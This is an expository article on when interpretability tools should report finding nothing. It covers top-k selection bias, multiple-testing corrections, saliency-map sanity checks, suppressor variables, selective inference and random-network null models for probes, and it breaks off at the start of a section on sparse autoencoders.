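# When an interpretability tool should report that it found nothing

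## What "nothing found" can mean, and why most tools never say it

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can read an explanation directly from them, so researchers have built tools that trace a behaviour to a place: a word of the input, a neuron, a layer, or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input). A site is a place that a tool identifies as responsible for a behaviour. Engineers look for sites so they can repair a model, and auditors so they can check whether it reaches its answers for acceptable reasons.

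Some behaviours do have a specific location in the model. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a standard test subject. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all, and each head carries information from earlier words to later ones. Given a sentence about Mary and John in which John hands a drink to somebody, the model supplies the name "Mary". Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, fed the model altered sentences and restored the normal signals of only a few heads. Restoring three heads recovered 0.964 of the behaviour, where 1 is full recovery.

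A computation is localized when a small part of the network carries out most of it. In a distributed computation, many parts each carry out a little, or can replace one another. A report that identifies a site where none exists is a false localization, which is this field's version of a false positive.

### Three families of tools

Attribution methods take in a network, an input and one number to explain, such as the score that the network gives to "Mary". They return a score for each part of the input or each internal component. The cheapest use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a component changes very slightly. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual value, so that the scores add up to the difference in output between the two ends. Costlier methods intervene on the network. Ablation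 removes a component's signal, and activation patching replaces it with the signal from another run. A common patching score is

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}},$$

which is 0 when the patch restores none of the behaviour and 1 when it restores all of it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, rate interventions as strong causal evidence and gradients as a local stand-in for them.

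A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that learns to read a property from a network's activations. The researcher supplies activations from some layer, with a label for each (such as whether the sentence's subject is plural), and gets back an accuracy. Repeating this for every layer or head shows where the property is easiest to read, but not whether the network uses it there.

Circuit discovery looks for a circuit, a subnetwork proposed as the part of the model that performs a task. It starts with pairs of prompts and a graph of the network, in which components are nodes and the signals between them are edges. In each pair, the clean prompt triggers the behaviour and the corrupted prompt has a small change that breaks it. Some methods patch edges and prune those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching, a faster method, estimates the patching effects from gradients.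 The result is a sparse set of edges. Researchers then check the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's output when they replace everything outside it.

### The step that always gives an answer

All three families produce a long list of scores, and somebody has to turn the list into a finding. Zhang and colleagues give the usual step in two forms. One keeps every component $o_j$ whose score $s_j$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, and the other keeps the $k$ highest scores:

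$$\{\,o_j : s_j \ge \tau\,\} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \operatorname{arg\,top}k_{\,j}\; s_j .$$

A tool that reports its top k results always returns something. Any list of 144 numbers has a largest member, even if the numbers are random, and any set of probes has a best layer. A threshold can exclude everything, but not if an analyst sets it as a percentile or lowers it until the circuit reaches a convenient size.

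Ranking also discards the absolute effect sizes needed to report "nothing." *HydraHead* (2026), a project that sorts attention heads by function, discusses a fast approximation of patching scores that is accurate enough to rank the heads but not to measure absolute effects. That is sensible for picking k heads for special treatment, but whether the top head matters at all depends on the absolute size of its effect.

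Tests of the tools can have the same problem. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes a positive control, a system known to contain the mechanism researchers are looking for. The control consisted of brain-scan tasks in which the correct region is known, and a method scored a hit if it ranked that region among its top three. A hit rate ignores whatever else the method highlighted, so the study had to count false positives separately.

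### A worked example with 144 heads

Suppose that all 144 heads in GPT-2 small contribute equally to some behaviour, so each accounts for about 0.007 of the effect. Suppose too that each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.007. A researcher measures every head and picks out the ones with the highest scores.

The largest of 144 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.63 standard deviations above the mean. The top head therefore scores about 0.007 + 2.63 × 0.007 = 0.025, or about 3.6 times its true share. The top ten heads together seem to carry about 20% of the effect, but they actually carry 7%. If the researcher measures the top head again on fresh prompts, its expected score drops back to 0.007, because the new errors are independent of the ones that ranked it first.

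Errors of this size do occur. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how the scores of edges in GPT-2 small vary from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching, and it often exceeded the mean with edge attribution patching, which is faster. The error in the example is roughly what a fast method gives on a single prompt. Averaging over 100 prompts would shrink it tenfold, and the top head would then score about 0.009, close to its true value.

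More data corrects the inflated score but not the ranking, because some head will still rank first by chance. When Méloux and colleagues redrew their prompt sets at random and ran circuit discovery again, the overlap between two circuits (the number of edges they shared, divided by the number that appeared in either) averaged 0.56. They tentatively suggest that a stable circuit should reach at least 0.8.

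Choosing what to test and then testing it on the same data is circular analysis, or "double dipping". Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, recommend using separate data for the two steps. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, follows that advice. It scans all 1,152 heads of a model on one set of prompt pairs, uses a second set to decide how many heads to keep, and tests the chosen heads once on a third set, comparing them with random heads from the same layers. The selection must keep at least one head, so only the final comparison could show an empty result.

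*Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* (Goltermann, Winter and colleagues, 2026) measured inflated scores in brain imaging by relating body mass index to grey matter in 3,401 scans. At the most strongly related voxel (a small cube of brain tissue), body mass index explained 3.6% of the variance. In random samples of 25 people, the average estimate at that voxel was 9.1%. At a voxel with no relationship, one sample gave an estimate of 42.9%. The team had fixed these voxels beforehand, so small samples alone produced the inflation. Picking the best voxel afresh in each sample would have added to it.

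### Many tests at once

Significance tests can let the list come back empty, but they need to be corrected for the number of components tested. A test at the 5% level flags, on average, 5% of the components that do nothing. Across 144 inert heads that makes about 7 false hits, and if the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is below one in a thousand. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. Each head must then pass at 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the chance of any false hit at or below 5%.

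In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An uncorrected analysis found active voxels in the fish, but Makin and Orban de Xivry recount that none remained after standard corrections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation of a system with no relevant mechanism, and collects examples from networks with random weights.

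Testing more candidates produces more false hits. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a long list of candidate concepts called "features", may supply 32,000 of them. Even if none were related to the task, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 1,600. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all hits, and concluded that only about 25% of the highly active features in one layer held information about the task. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the problems for statisticians to solve.

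Correction makes the threshold stricter. Goltermann and colleagues point out that estimates must then be more extreme to pass, so the scores that pass overstate the truth by more. Fresh data are still necessary after correction.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't settle the case of the 144 equal heads either, since each of them does contribute something. With an error of 0.007, an uncorrected test would flag about 24 of them. A corrected test would flag fewer than one on average, and about half of such studies would flag none. With 100 times as many prompts, the corrected test would flag all 144. The number of heads flagged in the same network therefore depends on the threshold and the size of the dataset.

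### What an empty result stands for

"Nothing found" can mean three things. The model may have no such mechanism, as when an auditor looks for the source of a bias that the model does not have. The mechanism may exist but be spread across several sites. Or the evidence may be too weak to decide. An auditor who mistakes weak evidence for absence will clear a model that needed more testing.

That mistake is common well outside AI. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) estimates that around half of scientific papers report a non-significant result as "no effect". He recommends an equivalence test, for which the researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter. He imagines comparing the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting, where a difference under 10 beats per minute doesn't matter. An ordinary test gives p = 0.245, which leaves open whether the heart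 rates differ. If the data also rule out a difference of more than 10 beats in either direction, the researcher can report that there is no meaningful difference. If they rule it out in only one direction, the result is inconclusive and the researcher needs data from more deer.

An equivalence test would produce the correct report for the 144 heads. Suppose the auditor decides in advance that a site must carry at least 5% of the effect to count as a finding. The top head scores 0.025, and its 90% confidence interval reaches up to about 0.037. Every other head lies lower. The auditor can then report that no single head carries 5% of the effect, even though the data were too noisy to rank the heads.

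This holds only if the scores capture what each head does. As *HydraHead* notes, removing one head understates its role when a backup takes over. When several pathways are each sufficient (overdetermination), every head can look dispensable.

Predicting a behaviour successfully does not show where it is located either. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) warns that a small set of neurons can predict a behaviour very well without being the only set that does, and recommends judging detection and localization separately. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), seven patching tests found no compact site for a behaviour that was easy to detect, which could mean that the mechanism is distributed or that the methods were inadequate.

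A single negative verdict can hide such differences. Asiaee's procedure returns "Certified" once a confidence bound clears a target, and "Not certified" if the sample budget runs out first. With a target of 0.90, a heavily pruned digit-recognition network was not certified because its fidelity was about 0.1. The three heads that recover 0.964 of the name-completion behaviour were also not certified within 2,000 samples when Asiaee used a conservative type of confidence interval, but a sharper type certified them after 110 samples.

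To claim that a mechanism is absent, a researcher has to know the tool's power, which is the probability of detecting a mechanism that is there. For any one of the 144 equal heads, the corrected test with an error of 0.007 has a power of about 0.5%, so a null result is almost no evidence of absence. Positive controls are the practical way to estimate power. A null model instead shows what scores the tool gives when there is nothing to find. It is a comparison system that lacks the mechanism, such as the same network with random weights.

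An ordinary experiment can include smaller controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats each patch on an equal number of random heads, and again with signals from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens. It credits the circuit only when the real patch outperforms both controls.

Most tools have no way to abstain, that is, to explicitly decline to name a site because the evidence does not settle the matter. Abstaining helps only if the tool's confidence is calibrated, so that about 90% of the reports it gives at 90% confidence are right. A bare ranking includes no confidence level to check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks instead for confidence sets, which contain every explanation the data cannot rule out. The evidence singles out a site when the set has one member, but not when it has a hundred incompatible ones.

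## Heat maps that point to a feature the model does not use

An attribution method scores every pixel in an image, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map (or saliency map) over the image. An auditor might use one to check whether a hospital's X-ray model relies on the bones or on a tag in the corner of the film. If the heat map highlights the tag, the auditor would naturally conclude that the model relies on it. Researchers can test that kind of conclusion by training models that ignore the tag and checking whether the heat map highlights it anyway.

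### Where the scores come from

Gradient saliency, the simplest method, assigns pixel $i$ the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$, where $F(x)$ is the network's score for a class. The method misses any feature whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though the whole output is due to $x$.

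Their remedy was integrated gradients. For images, the baseline $x'$ is usually a black picture, and pixel $i$ gets

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. This agreement holds in general, and the rule is called completeness:

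$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Completeness also means that some input has to get credit. A network with random weights might output 0.3 for a black picture and 0.7 for a photograph. The pixel scores must then add up to 0.4, so at least one pixel gets a positive score even though the network has learned nothing. The map can be zero everywhere only if the two outputs are equal.

Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to an input that the function does not depend on at all. This safeguard rarely applies in an image network, because nearly every pixel enters the arithmetic, including pixels that would never change a decision. Completeness also does not determine how to divide the credit. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. Another complete method, which averages over the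 orders in which the inputs could be switched from their baseline values to their actual values, gives each input half.

The display adds a problem of its own. Plotting software commonly divides the scores by the largest one in the map:

$$m_i = \frac{|s_i|}{\max_j |s_j|}.$$

If the software divides every score by the largest one, the brightest pixel always has the value 1. Scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 then produce the same picture as scores a thousand times smaller. A heat map can come out dark only if the software keeps the original units and hides every score below a level the analyst chose in advance.

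### The randomization checks of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the trained model. In one check, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new maps with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorize them. That network reached over 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both checks.

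When the model's weights were randomized, the maps from plain gradients changed substantially, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps as before, and so did its hybrid with Grad-CAM. For integrated gradients, the signs of the scores stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. An edge detector, which involves no model, produced pictures much like some of these maps.

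These checks can also mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their results depend on the task and the data. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both yield maps of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The 2021 study used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both picked out the correct object and passed the checks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticizes the version that randomizes the network starting from the output layer.

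Passing the test also proves little. A method that returned new random noise every time would pass, because its maps would always change. Random networks are useful null models for many kinds of tools, but an auditor asking about the hospital tag needs a comparison with a trained, accurate model that ignores the tag.

### A tag that the model ignores

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built such models for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognizing ten breeds of dog. They made other models depend on an artifact by adding it to the training images of one class. The artifact was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

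The researchers then measured directly how much each model depended on the artifact. They took images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the artifact, and counted how often the model switched to the artifact's class. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and all three artifacts. They trained five of each.

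The false-alarm measure compares the normal model's heat map with the spurious model's heat map for the same test image, which contains the artifact. A variant compares the normal model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. Both use a standard index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Unrelated natural images score below 0.005, and the team treats 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

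The table shows how closely the maps resembled the ideal tag-only map. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Task and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee, relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
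| Knee, ignores tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breed, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breed, ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for models that ignored it than for models that relied on it. For integrated gradients, the gap between the two kinds of model was 0.21 on bone age and 0.02 on dogs. An auditor usually has one model, so they would see the result for only one kind and could not compare the two. The direct comparison between normal and spurious models gave similarities of 0.45 to 0.73 for the tag.

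These figures are average similarities. They show that the methods assigned importance to the tag in every task, but they do not measure how often a person looking at the maps would have wrongly concluded that the model used the tag.

With the blurred background, the maps made the opposite error and missed a feature the model used. For models that relied on the blur, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35. An auditor who saw no highlighted artifact therefore could not rule out that the model relied on one.

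TCAV did better on false alarms. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and the method measures how sensitive a class is to that concept. Adebayo and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times per concept and tested the scores for significance, and the normal models did not appear to rely on the artifacts. However, the user has to think of the artifact first.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave normal models a median of 4, so the maps' false alarms did not lead to widespread rejection of normal models. They gave spurious models a median of 3, even when the researchers had warned them about possible artifacts. Only people who had the warning and used TCAV rejected the spurious models, giving them a median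 of 2.

In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious models, and argues more hopefully that some methods may reveal artifacts the user does not know about. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) reaches a more negative conclusion about methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that if the inputs do not interact, each one gets the score it would get on its own. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the others. The theorems show that, for moderately flexible models, users cannot conclude that these methods help them identify spurious features better than guessing unless they make strong assumptions about the data or the training.

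### A watermark on cats and dogs

In a well-known 2019 demonstration, a heat map for a horse-or-car classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Many people took this as proof that heat maps expose shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment missing from that demonstration, which included models for which the watermark was not useful.

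One experiment used classifiers trained on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. For one group of models, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. For a balanced group, it appeared on half of each. A third group trained on pictures without it. The first group learned to rely on the watermark. Its score on a standard accuracy scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. The balanced group scored 0.89 whether or not the test images had watermarks.

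All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Pixels in the watermark area got about twice the image's average importance, compared with about the average when the same picture had no watermark. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores. The difference in training between the shortcut group and the balanced group explained only 2% to 3%.

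An edge filter that used no model gave a similar pattern. Clark and colleagues also reversed the color coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The models classified as well as before. But integrated gradients and two other methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, at least for models trained with watermarks, which means that much of the score came from the brightness values themselves.

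The balanced group is better evidence than the models that had never trained on watermarks, even though those models had the highest watermark scores. Their accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced test set, so the unfamiliar watermark affected them slightly. The study tested only one type of network, with each method at its default settings.

Even in the balanced group, a heat map that highlights the watermark could be right. The watermark may not affect a model's output because the model has learned to subtract it from the picture, and to do that the model would have to use the watermark's pixels.

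### Inputs that only carry noise

Statisticians call an input of this kind a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target, but it helps the model to remove noise from another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two inputs. The target $z$ is either 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is random noise that has nothing to do with it:

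$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z .$$

The model predicts $z$ perfectly, although $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting it. Suppose that $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, so $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_2$ a score of −3. The scores add up to the output, 1, as completeness requires. A heat map of absolute values would show $x_2$, which is pure noise, at 75% of the maximum intensity.

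Whether this is a false localization depends on the question the auditor is asking. The model does use $x_2$, and setting it to zero would raise the output from 1 to 4. Ablation and shuffling would flag it too. The mistake is to infer from this that $x_2$ is related to the target. Wilming and colleagues tentatively require an important feature to be statistically associated with the target, and most of the popular methods they analyzed fail by that standard. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't help, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input.

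The distinction matters in audits for bias. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that a model may use a sensitive attribute only to remove that attribute's influence from the other inputs. If a heat map highlights race in a model that predicts reoffending, the model could be prejudiced or could be correcting for prejudice. If it is correcting for prejudice, deleting the input might make it less fair.

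One remedy is to score each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, $\text{Cov}(x_1, f) = 1$ and $\text{Cov}(x_2, f) = 0$, so the suppressor drops out. This works because the covariance draws on the data as well as the model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea with a method called PatternLocal. It approximates the model near one input by a linear function $\tilde{y} = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and then measures how each input varies with $\tilde{y}$ in similar training examples:

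$$a_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_i, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}(\tilde{y})} .$$

On synthetic images where the locations of the relevant features were known, PatternLocal generally produced fewer false positives than the established attribution methods. But when the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, simple edge filters did as well or better. The researchers also tuned every method using the known locations, which nobody has for a real model.

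PatternLocal corrects how credit is divided among the inputs and can give a suppressor a score of zero, but it cannot report that it found nothing, because it cannot give every input a score of zero. In the basic form above, multiplying each $a_i$ by its weight and summing gives $\text{Var}(\tilde{y})/\text{Var}(\tilde{y}) = 1$, so at least one score must differ from zero.

### A p-value for the bright region

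Choosing a region because it lit up in an image's heat map, then testing it on the same image, is double dipping. Collecting new data to avoid this is not always possible, since an analyst may have only one scan of a patient. The analyst can instead use selective inference, which tests the region on the same data but corrects the p-value for how the region was chosen.

A single pixel shows the principle. Suppose that its value is pure noise from a standard normal distribution, and that the software highlights it only if the value exceeds 2. The observed value is 2.2. An ordinary one-sided test gives p = 0.014, which looks significant. But the analyst would never have run the test on a value below 2, so the fair comparison is with other values above 2:

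$$\Pr(Z \ge 2.2 \mid Z \ge 2) = \frac{0.0139}{0.0228} \approx 0.61 .$$

The evidence disappears. A value of 4 would have given a selective p-value of about 0.0014, so a strong signal survives the correction.

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, did this for whole regions of brain scans. A heat map picks out the pixels above a threshold, and the test compares the average brightness of that region with the same region in a healthy person's scan. The null hypothesis is that the underlying averages are equal. The p-value is

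$$p = \Pr\big(|Z| \ge |Z_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\big),$$

where $Z$ is the difference in brightness and $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every value of $Z$ for which the network would have highlighted exactly the same region. The hard part is finding $\mathcal{Z}$. The method holds everything else in the two images fixed and varies only $Z$. Many image networks consist of steps that are linear in pieces, so each pixel's heat-map score changes along straight segments, and a program can calculate exactly where it crosses the threshold.

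In one scan without a tumor, the heat map highlighted a region whose ordinary p-value was 0.00 but whose selective p-value was 0.43. In a scan with a tumor, both p-values were 0.00. On 1,000 pure-noise images at each of several sizes, the selective test controlled false positives at a 5% significance level and the ordinary test did not. A Bonferroni correction also controlled them, but it had the lowest power, because an image with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible regions to correct for.

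With this test, a heat map can be blank, because the software displays a region only if its selective p-value is below 0.05. A blank map does not prove that the scan is normal, since the test may have missed a faint tumor. The p-values also assume that the noise is normally distributed and of known size.

A bigger limitation for auditors is that the null hypothesis is about the image, not the model's reasoning. Suppose a patient's film has a hospital tag and the reference film does not. If the heat map highlights the tag, the test will correctly detect a difference there, with a small p-value, even if the model ignores tags. Selective inference would have removed the false tumor but not the false alarms in the 2022 study.

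### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

The statistical approach has spread to more kinds of models. *si4onnx* (2025) is a software package that computes selective p-values for heat maps, anomaly detectors and image segmentation. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) covers networks that process graphs. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (September 2026) applies the method to pathology. The software there also chooses the reference cases by their similarity to the patient's, and the test corrects for this choice while controlling the false-positive rate exactly.

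*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies, pixel by pixel, that small changes to the input will not alter the attribution. Certification protects against fragile maps but not against consistent errors, such as the one involving the watermark in the cat and dog pictures.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. It proposes averaging over many models, which gives correlated features equal credit and leaves their order open. This is a limited kind of abstention, because the tool still credits both features in a correlated pair.

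The test closest to the auditor's question is a 2020 method that Miwa and colleagues describe. It replaces part of the input with plausible alternatives and tests whether the model's prediction differs from what the replacements would lead one to expect. Its null hypothesis is about the model, so the test should usually report "nothing found" for a tag that the model ignores. But it can test only a manageable number of regions, which a person or an object detector has to propose, and choosing them by looking at the image brings back the selection problem. The simplest check for a suspected hospital tag is to add it to films that lack it and count how many decisions change, as the 2022 study did to sort its models.

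## Probes and sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon and compared the signal in 8,064 voxels while they showed it photographs and during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, they flagged 16 voxels, several of which formed a cluster in the fish's brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about 8 false hits at that threshold (0.001 × 8,064), and false hits tend to cluster because the software smooths the image, which makes neighboring voxels alike. When they corrected for multiple tests, they flagged no voxels, even at a permitted error rate of 25%.

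Many researchers skipped that correction at the time. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant articles in NeuroImage in 2008 applied it, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did.

With the salmon, everybody knew in advance that the right answer was "nothing". An empty map of a living brain is harder to interpret, because real effects may lie just below the threshold. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend in *Go Figure* that weaker results be shown faintly instead of hidden.

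Researchers can check an interpretability tool by running the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the random network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 before correction. Those correlations were weak, and a standard correction for multiple tests should remove them. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network. Correction does not remove these, because a random network's activations do carry information about the text.

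### A p-value from random networks

The paper's remedy is a Monte Carlo test, which compares the trained network with many random ones. The researcher first chooses a null model and a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy. They run the method on the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$. Then they repeat the whole procedure, including training a new probe, on $B$ random copies to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

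$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where # counts the random copies that score at least as high as the trained network.

If training had made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same family as the $B$ random copies. Its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ networks, so its chance of coming first would be $1/(B+1)$. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just under the usual 5% threshold. If one random copy matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 copies, the minimum is 0.0099.

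The test is valid for any number of copies, but with too few, no result can stay significant after a correction for multiple tests. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. No layer can reach that with fewer than 239 copies. Recording only the best layer's score for each network and running one test on those scores requires fewer copies. Picking the best layer then favors the random copies as much as the trained network.

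A method that includes this test can report that it found nothing. With 20 copies, a random network would still wrongly pass about one time in 21.

### Three probing experiments

In its first experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the average activation in each layer of BERT on 1,000 sentences. It then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer. Many studies would have reported the margin over random guessing as evidence that BERT represents sentiment throughout.

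A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own vector. The probe can then use the average over a sentence to detect roughly which words are present, and a word like "awful" is often enough to identify the sentiment. The result does not prove that training added nothing, because the trained model's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might show a clear difference.

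The second experiment used part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" and "verb", for the words in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and was higher than in the random copies only in those layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the words at the network's input) and survives a pass through random layers.

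For the third, the researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small model from a family built for research. They kept the trained embeddings in all 100 comparison models and randomized only the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning they explained 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The trained layers therefore add geographical information, but most of what a probe can read comes from the embeddings. Researchers who compared the last layer only with guessing would have attributed all of this information to the layers.

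### Random labels for testing the probe

A probe can also score well because it is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this by randomizing the labels instead of the network. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. No language model has learned this scheme, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

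They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, with a linear classifier and with small neural networks that had one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three did equally well on the real task, but the large network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing words. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large network did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

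Control tasks can also change which layer looks responsible. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may exist only because word identity is easier to read there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. The English word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model only memorizes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompting method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the study, although another comparison had shown the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction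 to the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels, which researchers rely on when they credit all of the control accuracy to the probe.

Researchers still use the idea, adapting the controls to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, to measure how much the probe gains from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, so they were detecting more than position. The average margin was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen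 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Probes need labels, so a researcher has to know which property to look for. Sparse autoencoders produce their own list of candidates. They approximate an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

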